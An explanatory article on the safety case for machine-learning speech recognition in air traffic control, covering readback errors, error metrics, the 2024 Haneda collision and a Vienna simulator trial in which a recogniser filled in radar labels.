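# Certifying machine-learning tools for air traffic control, and the communication errors they catch or cause

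## How controllers, pilots and flight data depend on speech

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart, in the air and on the ground, and keeps traffic moving. Tower controllers handle the runways, approach controllers handle arriving and departing flights, and en-route controllers handle the long stretch in between. Most of them still direct aircraft by voice. A controller speaks an instruction on a radio frequency that many flights share, and the pilot repeats it.

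Computers track each flight by radar, store its plan and warn of predicted conflicts, but they receive the content of radio conversations only when a controller enters it by hand. According to *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service, this typing and clicking takes up to a third of controllers' time.

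Speech recognition software could take over the typing and compare what the pilot repeated with what the controller said. Work on recognisers for training simulators began in the late 1980s, but live control rooms have been slower to adopt them. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* that industry had not yet added the technology to its air traffic systems, partly because European law requires a rigorous safety assessment first. Smaller operators have since become interested. Ryan (2026), in *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*, reported on 1 December that a contractor that runs American control towers plans to use AI to transcribe communications, investigate incidents and train controllers.

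Any such tool can remove human errors but will also make errors of its own. Whether the tool is worth using depends on where each error arises in the chain from speech to flight data, and on who or what can catch it.

### One clearance and its readback

Suppose a controller wants a cruising flight with the callsign "Lufthansa two seven victor" to descend to flight level 200, or roughly 20,000 feet. (A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet, measured against a standard air pressure.) The controller checks that no other traffic is in the way, presses the transmit key and says, "Lufthansa two seven victor, descend flight level two hundred." An instruction or permission that a controller gives to a flight, like this one, is called a clearance.

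The pilot answers, "Descend flight level two hundred, Lufthansa two seven victor." This repetition is called the readback. Under the European rules of the air, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which Britain has kept in its own law, pilots must always read back certain items, including routes, levels, headings, speeds, altimeter settings, new radio channels, and every clearance to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway. The same rules require the controller to listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

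The loop can fail in two places. A pilot makes a readback error by repeating 8,000 feet when cleared to 7,000, leaving out the altitude, or not answering. A controller who then fails to notice or correct the error makes a hearback error. Hearback errors are hard to spot from the cockpit because most crews take silence after a readback as confirmation, according to SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), an entry in an online library of aviation safety. Controllers often say nothing because the frequency is busy and the next flight is waiting, so the pilot can't tell from silence whether the controller has checked the readback or missed a mistake in it.

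Pilots and controllers tend to hear the clearance they expected, and a listener can mistake a heading of 280 degrees for flight level 280. SKYbrary lists an incident on 21 March 2022 in which the crew of an Airbus A320 read back a descent clearance incorrectly and nobody noticed. The aircraft descended past its cleared level towards another A320. A predictive alert prompted the controller to call the crew several times, but they did not answer, and the two aircraft crossed at the same level, 3.8 nautical miles apart.

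### The entry in the radar label

Around the time of the readback, the controller also has to enter the clearance into the computer. Each aircraft on the screen has a radar label beside it, a small block of text with the callsign and the clearances entered for that flight. In the display that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe, the controller clicks on one of nine fields in the label, opens a drop-down menu and picks the new value. Controllers once wrote the same information on paper strips. The electronic replacements make it available to other software but tend to raise the controller's workload, as Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*.

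The entry becomes part of the flight data, the system's record of each flight's plan and current clearances. Several tools rely on this record, including one that compares the height reported by an aircraft's transponder with the level in the label. According to SKYbrary's *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* (2025), this tool normally ignores differences below about 200 feet and does not warn while an aircraft is climbing or descending towards its cleared level. By the time it warns, the aircraft has usually left the level it should have kept. A misheard clearance can be caught earlier if the transponder also transmits the level the pilots have selected on the autopilot. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, describes an alert that appears when this selected level differs from the one the controller has stored.

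Medium-term conflict detection looks further ahead, predicting flight paths up to 20 minutes into the future and reporting pairs of flights that may come too close. According to a FlightGlobal report on early field trials, its inputs include the latest clearances that controllers have entered. The system also uses the predicted path to estimate when a flight will reach the next sector, the block of airspace under another controller, and sends that estimate ahead. The colour of a flight's label, which shows whether the controller must attend to that flight, may also depend on the predicted path. At airports, the ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, requires tower controllers to enter every clearance electronically so that software can detect conflicting clearances or a vehicle that strays from the one it was given.

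Problems arise when the route a controller gives a pilot differs from the route entered in the system. SKYbrary's *Route Adherence Monitoring (RAM)* describes the main cases. A busy controller may give a flight a new route by radio and forget to enter it. When the pilot follows the new route, the software registers a deviation and warns the controller, even though the aircraft is flying as instructed. Conflict detection still uses the old route, so it can report false conflicts and miss real ones. In other cases, a planning controller enters a new route, but a colleague busy with something more urgent never transmits it. The aircraft then stays on its old route, and the software correctly warns of a deviation.

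Automatic entry from speech should make forgotten entries rarer, but it also removes a cross-check that manual entry provides almost by accident. If a controller intends flight level 200 but says "two one zero", the pilot may repeat 210 and set the autopilot to it. A controller typing by hand will probably enter 200, and the mismatch with the autopilot setting will set off an alert. A speech tool would put 210 in the label, so all the data would agree, and the error would be caught only if the controller noticed the wrong number on the screen.

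### From sound to words to commands

A speech tool works in three steps, which Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues illustrate with the Lufthansa call. First, the recogniser turns the audio into the words "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". A second program then extracts the meaning in a fixed format, "DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL", where DLH is the code for Lufthansa and FL stands for flight level. Finally, the display puts 200 into the level field of that flight's label, where the controller can check it and correct it if necessary.

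The middle step is harder than it looks because controllers and pilots do not stick to the standard wording. *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2021) gives two versions of one call. In the first, the controller says good morning to Lufthansa two bravo alfa, confirms radar contact, and gives a descent to "flight level eight zero" and a speed of "two two zero knots". The second is "bravo alfa identified two twenty knots descend level eighty". Few of the words match, but both calls contain the same three items: contact confirmed, descend to level 80, and fly at 220 knots. European air traffic organisations and manufacturers have therefore agreed on a common set of rules, called an ontology, for writing down such meanings.

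Readback checking depends entirely on this step. In an example from *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues), a controller gives "speed bird two zero zero zero" a speed of 180 knots until four miles from a navigation beacon, and then a new radio frequency, reading out each digit. The pilot replies, "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven speed bird two thousand". Comparing the commands shows that this readback is correct, although a word-by-word comparison would find differences throughout.

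Most systems also give the recogniser a list of the flights now in the area. This helps with clipped callsigns. If the list contains EZY101D, "easy one delta" is enough to identify it. The list can also lead the recogniser to change what was said. If a controller clearly says "austrian two three one" and the only similar flight present is Austrian 331, the recogniser may output "three three one". That is probably what the controller meant, so the correction helps when filling in a label, but it could hide the error from a tool meant to catch slips of the tongue.

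Recognisers of this kind are trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers start with a large formula full of adjustable numbers, feed it recordings that people have already transcribed, and run a procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the output fits the transcripts. They then test it on recordings that were not used in training. HAAWAII, a European research project, collected more than 500 hours of British and Icelandic radio traffic, and people transcribed 40 of those hours word for word. CORDIS reports that just one hour of those transcripts improved word recognition twofold.

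Software can turn words into commands using either hand-written rules or a trained model. People writing rules have to foresee every phrase. HAAWAII's rules did not cover "on conversion", which tells a pilot to delay a speed change until the aircraft switches from one measure of speed to another, perhaps twenty minutes later. Programmers had to add it after Icelandic controllers tried the system. A trained model needs much less hand coding, but it needs suitable examples and can turn a simple call into a nonsensical command.

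### What the measures count

The oldest measure of a recogniser is the word error rate, which is the number of words it substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number spoken. It counts every word equally, so a harmless error can score worse than one that changes a flight level. The Lufthansa call has nine words. If the software outputs "three hundred" for "two hundred", one word in nine is wrong, which gives an error rate of 11%, and the flight's label shows a level 10,000 feet too high. If the call began with "good morning" and the software missed only that greeting, two words in eleven would be missing and the rate would be 18%, but the clearance would be intact.

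Researchers therefore also score whole commands. The command recognition rate is the share of spoken commands that the software extracts correctly, which means getting the callsign, the type of instruction, the value and any direction or condition all right. The command error rate counts wrong commands, and the rejection rate counts those for which the software produced nothing usable. In an example from Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, there are four items to find. The software gets two right (50%), reports a left turn as a right turn and invents a routing that nobody gave (two errors, 50%), and misses a speed instruction (25%). The three rates add up to 125% because invented commands count as errors even though they match no spoken command.

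The same paper shows that word errors and command errors are only loosely related. Commands in recordings from Prague's operations room averaged seven words. If errors were random and every word had to be right, a word error rate of 2.8% would leave 82% of commands correct (0.972 to the seventh power). The software got 96.6% right, since it can often recover a command from an imperfect transcript. Error rates also depend on which command types are counted, so a published rate means little without a list of them. On Prague recordings, the command error rate rose from 2.0% to 12.7% when the evaluation included greetings and farewells, which the software had extracted but the human annotators had never marked.

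For a tool that warns of readback errors, two further measures matter. The detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags. The false alarm rate, as researchers in this field use it, is the share of its alerts that are wrong. (Elsewhere the phrase often means the share of correct cases that set off an alert, which can be a very different number.)

If 20 of 1,000 exchanges contain a readback error, a detector that correctly judges 85% of the erroneous readbacks and 85% of the correct ones will flag 17 of the 20 errors, but also 147 of the 980 correct readbacks. Because errors are so rare, about 90% of its 164 alerts are false. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues reach 88% with a slightly rougher count, and they warn that controllers who get too many false alerts will most likely start to ignore them. For even half of its alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could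 wrongly flag only 17 of the 980 correct readbacks, or less than 2%.

### Support, control and approval

Nearly all of these tools offer decision support, which means they inform a person who then decides. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* explains that when conflict detection finds a possible conflict, it notifies the planning controller, who weighs the information and chooses whether to act or keep watching. Under automatic control, the machine would choose the instruction and send it. Speech tools that fill in labels don't quite fit either category. They issue no instructions to aircraft, but if the controller misses a wrong value, every other tool that uses the flight data will include it in its calculations.

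Approval works differently on the ground and in the air. The maker of an aircraft part has to show an aviation authority that the design meets published airworthiness requirements. The authority then certifies the design, and the approval covers every copy built to it. Ground equipment also needs evidence that it performs to its specification, but that evidence is not enough for a control centre to use it. The organisation that runs the centre must assess the change to its service as a whole, including procedures, controller training, airspace and traffic. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues apply the test that the service must be at least as safe after the change as before it.

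Going place by place makes sense because results differ between sites. Given perfect transcripts, the command extractor in the 2021 measurement paper found 98.5% of commands in Prague's operational recordings and 94.8% in Vienna's. The gap came partly from imperfect reference annotations and partly from Vienna's phraseology, which deviates more from the standard.

Such an assessment begins with hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm, such as a correct clearance appearing in the wrong aircraft's label. The assessors rate each hazard's severity by its worst credible effect, from an accident down to no immediate effect on safety. The severity sets a safety objective, the highest frequency at which the hazard may occur. The European scheme that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used limits accidents to one in a billion flight hours and the mildest class of incident to one in a thousand.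 A centre that handled 500,000 flight hours a year could accept 500 of the mildest incidents a year and one accident in 2,000 years.

A recogniser that gets two commands in a hundred wrong falls far short of the stricter limits on its own, so the case for using it depends on the controller, and the alerts behind the controller, catching nearly all of its mistakes before they do harm. No trial can run long enough to observe an accident rate of one in a billion hours. Authorities therefore also look at how the developer built and tested the software, and they ask for more evidence where a failure could do more harm. The software's assurance level sets how much of this evidence the developer must produce. A reviewer can look for the limits of hand-written rules by reading the source code, but a trained model has no comparable text to read. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues concede that a model's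 output is hard to predict even when nothing important in the input seems to have changed.

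## The Haneda runway collision of 2024

At 17:47 on 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed on runway 34R at Tokyo's Haneda airport and ran into a coast guard Bombardier DHC-8 standing on the centreline. The smaller aircraft, which was about to carry earthquake relief supplies to Niigata, caught fire at once, and five of its six crew died. All 379 people on the Airbus escaped before fire destroyed it. The coast guard crew's last exchange with the tower contained no readback error, so the accident is a hard test for any tool that compares a pilot's words with a controller's.

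The investigation is still open, according to Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026), a paper for a September meeting of civil aviation directors. The fullest account so far is the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024). The board's latest publication is its second progress report (2025), which is in Japanese. The board thinks three things probably combined to cause the collision: the coast guard crew believed they had permission to enter the runway, the tower did not notice them there, and the Airbus pilots did not see them until just before the impact.

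### What the controller said and what the crew understood

The tower controller wanted the coast guard aircraft to take off in the gap between the Airbus and the next arrival. Four departing aircraft were ahead of it on the taxiway, so the controller sent it to C5, a side entrance partway along the runway. At 17:45:14 the controller told the crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where an aircraft on a taxiway stops before entering the runway. Four seconds later the first officer answered, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." The controller found no error in the readback and watched the aircraft turn towards C5.

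The captain, who survived, remembered a different instruction: "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one." "Line up and wait" is the standard instruction to enter a runway and stop on it. He also remembered repeating those words with the first officer and later hearing a takeoff clearance, but the recordings contain neither. The tower and the aircraft had no further radio contact after the correct readback.

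The cockpit recording supports the captain's recollection, which alone would be weak evidence of what he understood at the time because he gave it after the crash. He repeated "Number one" and "C5" aloud. At 17:45:25, eleven seconds after the controller's instruction began, he called for the Before Takeoff Checklist, which coast guard crews run once they have permission to enter the runway. The first officer, who had just read the instruction back correctly, started the checklist. Neither of them said aloud what they thought the tower had cleared them to do.

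The phrase "number one" probably helped to mislead the crew. Haneda's tower numbers departures and arrivals separately, so the phrase meant that they were first among the departures, but the Airbus would still land ahead of them. Japanese procedures prescribe wording for an aircraft's place in the landing order but not in the takeoff order. The captain knew that other aircraft had been in front of him, and he assumed that the tower was giving priority to a relief flight. But the controller had checked the flight plan and decided that the flight didn't need priority.

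The coast guard crew also missed the tower's landing clearance to the Airbus, given at 17:44:56. They first called on that frequency 14 seconds later. They were running late after trouble with a generator and wanted to leave time to get home that night. In its second report, the Japan Transport Safety Board added the captain's fatigue to the factors under study, as well as his not having flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. The board also thinks the crew may not have checked with each other that the final approach was clear. They had made that check aloud about ten minutes earlier, before crossing another runway.

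At a third runway, a different controller had told the crew to "hold short", and both pilots repeated the phrase. At C5 they heard only "taxi to holding point", the wording that Japanese procedures call for when an aircraft cannot yet enter the runway from a side entrance. This phrase gives a destination but only implies that the crew must not enter the runway.

### Running a readback check on the transcript

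A readback checker would reduce the controller's call to a callsign, a taxi instruction to C5 and a place in the takeoff order. The first officer's reply uses a different order, omits the greeting and adds "thank you", but it contains the same three items. The readback error detector tested in Iceland compares items like these, so even a perfect version of it would not have flagged an error at Haneda.

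A readback checker would have been right not to raise an alert, because the crew read back the instruction correctly and nothing they transmitted showed that they had misunderstood it. If they had transmitted the "line up and wait" that the captain remembered saying, a checker could have caught the misunderstanding nearly two minutes before the collision, or about one minute before if they had said it at the edge of the runway.

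Software could instead flag risky wording, such as "number one" without "hold short". These warnings would be hard to use at Haneda, where departures from taxiway C5 are routine. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted 593 of them on ten sample days in 2022, more than a quarter of all departures from runway 34R. If controllers used the phrase for half of these departures, the software would produce about 30 warnings a day for this taxiway alone, nearly all of them for crews who had understood their instructions.

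### The warning on the tower's screens

Haneda's tower already had a tool that detected the error. Its runway occupancy monitoring system tracks aircraft by radar and transponder signals and warns when two are about to occupy the same runway. The warning turns the runway yellow on the controllers' screens and changes the colour of both aircraft's labels.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the coast guard crew to taxi to holding point C5 |
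| 17:45:18 | The first officer reads the instruction back correctly |
| 17:46:13 | The aircraft passes the holding point marking |
| 17:46:20 | The runway warning appears |
| 17:46:46 | The aircraft is lined up on the centreline |
| 17:47:12 | A radar controller asks the tower what is happening with the Airbus |
| 17:47:27 | The Airbus hits the coast guard aircraft |

The tower controller did not notice the warning, which was on the screens for 67 seconds before the impact. For the last 41 of those seconds, the coast guard aircraft stood in the path of the Airbus. Two seconds before the coast guard aircraft crossed the marking, the radar facility had asked for closer spacing between arrivals, and the controller had looked down from the window to check how many departures were due. The controller then focused on an aircraft that had stopped behind another, because two airliners had touched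 in a similar position six months earlier.

The warning made no sound, although a military-run tower at New Chitose had used a three-stage audible alarm on a similar system since 2013. Haneda had no rules for responding to the warning and gave no formal training on it. The board gives accounts from three controllers, all of whom had stopped relying on the system because it often lit up when nothing was wrong. Studies of controllers working with faulty alerts help explain why people miss warnings in such conditions. The board sees a parallel with a near-collision off Yaizu in January 2001, when controllers also had no rules for responding to a conflict alert and had not learned that it might fail to work as designed.

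One controller at the radar facility, who also had a screen showing the airport surface, saw that the coast guard aircraft appeared to be on the runway and wondered whether the Airbus would break off its landing. At 17:47:12 this controller asked the tower what was happening with the Airbus, but did not mention the other aircraft. The tower controller heard the question correctly, looked at the Airbus and saw a normal approach, and did not understand why the question was being asked.

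Haneda's monitoring system used only aircraft positions, so it could also warn about an aircraft that was on the runway as part of a normal, safe procedure. A better alert could have combined positions with the tower's instructions. If the flight data had included the instruction to this crew, software could have detected that they had permission only as far as C5 and raised an alarm as soon as they passed the marking. The alert would have come only a few seconds earlier. The larger benefit would be fewer needless warnings, and so perhaps more trust in the real ones. The accident record gives no false alarm rate for the old system, so the size of that benefit is a guess.

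Speech recognition could supply that entry without extra typing, so it might have helped at Haneda even though a readback check could not have. But if the recogniser wrongly entered "line up and wait", the software would treat the aircraft as cleared to be on the runway and might suppress the warning.

Lights can warn pilots directly. Haneda had stop bars, rows of red lights across the taxiway, but they were out of service for renewal. Working stop bars would probably have made no difference, because under the rules of the time controllers normally used them only when visibility fell to 600 metres or less, and that evening it was at least 10 kilometres. Japan is now extending runway status lights, which turn red automatically when a runway is unsafe to enter, to runways used for both takeoffs and landings at its major airports. It has also strengthened the controllers' alerts, which, like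 the status lights, don't depend on what anyone says or understands.

The last safeguard was the chance that the Airbus's three pilots would see the coast guard aircraft on the runway. They were approaching after dark, with no moon, and the only lights on the coast guard aircraft that were visible from behind were white, among the white lights of the runway surface.

### Six kinds of communication error

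Haneda belongs to one of several kinds of communication error, and a readback check is useful against only some of them.

| Error | What happens | What comparing clearance and readback would show |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard | The pilot hears a wrong value and repeats it | A mismatch |
| Misunderstood | The pilot repeats the right words and takes them to mean something else | Nothing |
| Wrong callsign | A pilot answers a call meant for another flight, or the controller addresses the wrong flight | A mismatch if the pilot answers with a different callsign, but nothing if the controller chose the wrong flight |
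| Missing readback | The pilot does not answer, or leaves out a required item | A gap |
| Blocked or unheard | Two people transmit at once, or the radio signal does not reach the listener | A gap if an expected reply is lost, but nothing if the tower never expected the call |
| Forgotten clearance | The exchange is correct, and the controller later forgets it or never enters it in the flight data | Nothing |

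These categories are hard to separate in practice. To a controller in the tower, for example, a blocked reply looks like a missing one. The distinction still matters for estimating a tool's benefit, because a detector can only reduce errors that leave a trace in the speech it receives.

A near miss in Washington shows what can happen when a spoken message never arrives. On 4 August 2026, Marine One, the American president's helicopter, and an Envoy Air jet came too close about two miles north of Reagan National Airport, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. Under standing agreements described by Airways, the helicopter's crew must call the tower three minutes before departure, and the airport must then stop all departures.

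The crew tried to make the call at least twice. CFJC Today reported that tower recordings show the controllers never heard it. Having heard no call, the controller cleared the jet for takeoff, and it was just becoming airborne when Marine One got through. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the aircraft came within 0.82 nautical miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically of each other, according to AVweb's *Radio Problems Preceded Marine One-DCA Incident*.

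In a meeting five days earlier, the pilots had confirmed to controllers that radio contact was "spotty", and they had agreed on a backup method. The backup also failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Marine One pilots knew about communication issues before close-call incident, NTSB says*. The FAA blamed a poor line of sight between the radios and the helicopter, and fixed the problem by moving the radios to the top of the tower.

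A speech recogniser connected to the tower's radio would have had nothing to transcribe. The procedure was also fragile, because the tower could not tell whether a call had been lost or the helicopter was staying on the ground. If the crew had needed to hear the tower's acknowledgement before lifting off, the same radio fault would have delayed the takeoff.

### How often readbacks are wrong and controllers notice

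Discussions of error rates usually start with a series of American studies from the 1990s. Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, analysed tapes of routine radio traffic, first from en route control in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) and later from towers and approach control. In each setting, fewer than 1% of controllers' messages led to a readback error.

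Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues cite a wider range, from one error in 100 exchanges to one in 16. Part of the spread may come from definitions. Counting every omitted item as an error gives a higher rate than counting only wrong values, and dividing by all messages gives a lower rate than dividing by only the clearances that need a readback.

Controllers notice about 90% of these errors in en-route control, 63% in towers and 50% in approach control, according to figures cited by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues. Combining those shares with the range of error rates gives a rough estimate of how often errors go unnoticed.

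| Setting | Errors noticed | Errors missed per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| En route | about 90% | 1 to 6 |
| Tower | 63% | 4 to 23 |
| Approach | 50% | 5 to 31 |

On these figures, a readback detector could help most in approach control and towers, where controllers miss the largest share of readback errors. En route, it would have to find the one error in ten that controllers miss. A detector could have a high detection rate and still add little safety if it mostly flagged errors that controllers already catch.

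The shares are uncertain because readback errors are rare. A study of 4,000 clearances with a 1% error rate would contain only 40 errors. If controllers noticed 25 of them, the measured share would be 63%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. The American tapes are also about thirty years old, and traffic, radio equipment and the mix of accents have changed since. A centre that wants to know what a detector would add needs to count errors on its own frequencies.

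Such counts also leave out cases like Haneda, because an analyst reviewing the tower's recording would have concluded that the crew read back the 17:45 instruction correctly and the controller checked the readback correctly.

Advocates of speech tools often cite a much larger figure, that miscommunication plays a part in 80% of aviation incidents. The figure is hard to trace, but a likely source is *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System*, a NASA study edited by Billings and Cheaney (1981). It found information transfer problems in more than 70% of some 28,000 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a confidential reporting scheme over five years.

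That finding does not support the modern claim. People chose which events to report, so the reports are not a representative sample of incidents. "Information transfer" also covered far more than radio calls, including exchanges between crew members and between controllers, and a problem mentioned in a report may not have caused the event. The 80% figure is reasonable evidence that communication trouble is common when things go wrong, but it does not estimate how many incidents a readback detector would prevent. That number must be lower, because such a detector has no effect on misunderstandings, unheard calls or forgotten clearances.

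## The Vienna trial of speech recognition that fills in radar labels

A tool that fills in the radar label from the controller's speech might help when a controller gives a clearance correctly but forgets to enter it, a mistake that a readback detector can't help with. In the autumn of 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Austro Control, which runs Austria's air traffic control, tested such a tool on simulated arrivals at Vienna. Nils Ahrenhold and colleagues give the full account in Helmke and Ohneiser's collection *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (2024).

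Twelve Austro Control controllers, with one to 20 years of experience, each worked four 35-minute runs at DLR's simulator in Braunschweig. At both 30 and 42 arrivals an hour, each controller did one run with the speech tool and one with only a mouse. In each run, one controller guided all the arrivals to a single runway, while people in another room played the pilots. The simulation had no departures, no flights passing through and no emergencies.

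With practice, the controllers' average rating of how hard they had worked in medium traffic fell from 5.5 out of 10 in the first run to 3.4 in the second. The researchers had planned for half the controllers to start with the tool, but because of a failed run, seven started with it and five without it. They therefore estimated the average effect of practice and removed it from the results.

### Purple values and a ten-second timer

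When the tool recognised a command, the new values appeared in purple in the flight's label, next to a green mark to accept them and a yellow mark to reject them. One click accepted or rejected all the values the tool proposed for that flight. To correct a single value, the controller opened the field's drop-down menu, as in the mouse-only runs. If the controller did nothing for ten seconds, the software accepted the values and turned them the same light green as every other entry.

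The timer saves a click on almost every command, but it leaves no way to tell afterwards whether the controller checked a value. Pilots face a similar ambiguity when a controller stays silent after a readback.

The mouse-only runs were harder than ordinary work at Vienna because the trial required controllers to enter every command. In their usual system they leave some out, including standard arrival routes and many headings. The comparison is fair for a future control room where every clearance has to be in the system, but it probably overstates how much the tool would help at Vienna under current practice.

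### How other data narrow the choices

The recogniser relied heavily on surveillance data. Software compiled a list of the callsigns in the airspace and passed it to the model that turns sound into words and to the program that extracts commands. The researchers later reran the recordings without the list, and also with perfect transcripts typed by people.

| | Commands correct | Commands wrong |
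|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, with the callsign list | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Recogniser, without the list | 66.9% | 22.1% |
| Perfect transcript, with the list | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Perfect transcript, without the list | 80.6% | 14.4% |

Without the list, more than a fifth of the commands would have been wrong, nearly always because the software got the callsign wrong. A perfect transcript solves only part of this problem, probably because controllers shorten callsigns.

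A related system for Frankfurt Airport, described by Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues in *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*, uses flight plans as well. It predicts which flights a controller is likely to call soon, based on which controller position is responsible for each flight and on times such as the planned engine start, the landing and the arrival at the stand.

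The Frankfurt software also discards commands that make no sense. If one transmission seems to contain both a left turn and a right turn, the extractor treats this as a recognition error and drops the command. The ground system then rejects an instruction to line up on the runway if the flight has just landed, and it ignores commands for flights that belong to another controller.

Such checks don't catch plausible errors, such as flight level 120 in place of 110, because both are sensible instructions for most arriving aircraft. The checks could also discard a correct but unusual command, and the controller would then have to notice that it was missing.

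### Recognition rates

The controllers spoke about 119,000 words during the trial, and the recogniser's word error rate was 3.1%. Rates for individual controllers ranged from 0.7% to 8.2%. Many of the errors were in digits, which matter because controllers use them to give headings and levels. The recogniser omitted the word "eight" 200 of the 5,422 times controllers said it.

For commands that belong in the label, the command recognition rate was 92.5% and the command error rate 2.4%. The tool produced nothing usable for the remaining 5%, which the controllers had to enter by hand. About one callsign in 165 was wrong. Several controllers complained about these errors in particular, which can leave one label out of date and put a false value in another.

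These rates are from 2022 and are now out of date. The trial also gives a rough ceiling for what better speech recognition could achieve with the same command extractor. Given perfect transcripts, the extractor got 99.3% of label commands right and 0.3% wrong. At that error rate, the runs with the tool would have produced about 19 wrong commands out of 6,384, instead of about 150. Controllers might find such rare errors harder to catch, since nearly every check would find nothing.

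### What ended up in the labels

To count the errors, the researchers had people transcribe every transmission and write down the commands in it. They replayed those commands through the display software to produce the labels the controllers should have had. A program then compared these with the labels that had been on the screen. An entry counted as correct if it matched what the controller said, so the method could not detect when a controller misspoke.

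In the table below, a value is missing if the controller spoke it but the label did not show it, whether the field stayed unchanged or received a wrong number. A value is extra if the label showed it but nobody had spoken it. The counts are adjusted for the effects of practice, and some totals differ by one from the sum of their column because of rounding.

| Label field | Missing, mouse only | Missing, speech tool | Extra, mouse only | Extra, speech tool |
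|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 58 | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| Speed | 70 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Heading | 108 | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Waypoint | 29 | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Arrival route | 90 | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| Descent or climb rate | 13 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Approach clearance or frequency change | 13 | 34 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 380 | 130 | 65 | 68 |

The tool cut missing values by about two-thirds but did not reduce extra ones. For headings and waypoints, the number of extra values more than doubled. Combined errors for altitude, which matters most for keeping aircraft apart, fell by half, from 3.5% of commands to 1.7%.

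The tool made the last field less complete, with missing values rising from 13 to 34. This field showed approach clearances and frequency changes on a fourth line of the label, which was visible only while the controller held the mouse over it. Controllers probably did not correct what they could not see, so the tool's safety depends partly on the layout of the label.

The trial's best-known result is that wrong or missing entries fell from 11% with the mouse alone to 4% with speech recognition. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report the same comparison as 11.6% against 3.4%, although their count of 617 errors in 6,320 commands for the mouse-only runs works out at 9.8%. Both comparisons use a first count that included some headings nobody expected the controllers to enter and counted certain mistakes twice. The corrected counts in the table give 7.0% against 3.1%.

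Even that comparison includes the headings and arrival routes that Vienna's controllers often leave out in normal work. Without those two fields, the figures are 4.6% and 2.9%, so the tool removes a bit more than a third of the errors instead of more than half.

The tool failed to fill in 7.5% of label commands correctly, and according to Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues the controllers corrected only about half of these failures. On the first count, 219 entries stayed wrong. Some of these may not have mattered, for example if the controller was about to replace the value anyway. But if controllers were the main safeguard for a tool with this error rate, they would need to correct nearly all of its failures.

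Ahrenhold and colleagues argue that existing alerts would keep the remaining errors from becoming dangerous, but the trial did not test this. Their argument is weakened because several of the alerts they list, including the monitors for cleared levels and routes, rely on the same flight data that a wrong label corrupts. They also suggest tracking controllers' eyes and drawing attention to any purple value the controllers have not looked at, which would address the problem more directly.

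### One error repaired and one let in

The same timer can help in one case and do harm in another. Suppose a controller in heavy traffic tells a flight to slow from 220 to 180 knots, and another pilot calls before the controller can enter the new speed with the mouse. In a mouse-only system, the label may still show 220 several minutes later. Software that relies on the label will then predict too early an arrival time.

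With the speech tool, 180 appears in purple and becomes the accepted entry ten seconds later, even if the controller has forgotten it. In the trial, controllers using only a mouse missed or mistyped 70 of 1,102 speeds. With the tool, 17 of 1,183 were missing.

Suppose the controller clears a flight to descend to flight level 110 and the recogniser outputs 120. The pilot correctly reads back 110. The controller hears the expected number and turns to another aircraft, and after ten seconds the flight data contain 120.

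The aircraft descends to 110 as instructed. If the system receives the level selected on the autopilot, it can quickly alert the controller to the mismatch. Otherwise, the level monitor may warn only after the aircraft has passed through 120, and the controller will have to work out that the label is wrong and the pilot is right. In the meantime, conflict detection is based on the aircraft stopping at 120, so it is less likely to catch a conflict with another flight at 110 if the controller has overlooked it.

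### Workload, measured and reported

The clearest gain was a reduction in manual work. Controllers entered values with 5,367 clicks in the mouse-only runs and 126 in the runs with the tool. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) reports that manual entry took 12,800 seconds in 14 hours of simulation without the tool and 405 seconds with it, a drop from a quarter of the working time to less than 1%. These figures exclude the time controllers spent reading the purple values, so they overstate the saving in attention.

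The researchers measured controllers' spare attention with a side task. A touchscreen showed the name of a colour in letters of a different colour, such as "red" in green letters, and the controller had to pick the colour of the letters. Controllers could do this for up to ten minutes in each run, whenever the traffic allowed.

| Traffic | Correct answers, mouse only | Correct answers, speech tool |
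|---|---|---|
| 30 arrivals an hour | 34.3 | 47.8 |
| 42 arrivals an hour | 19.9 | 34.2 |

Controllers handling 42 arrivals an hour with the tool had as much attention to spare as when they handled 30 with a mouse. The safety benefit depends on whether a control centre keeps that margin for emergencies or uses it up by giving each controller more traffic.

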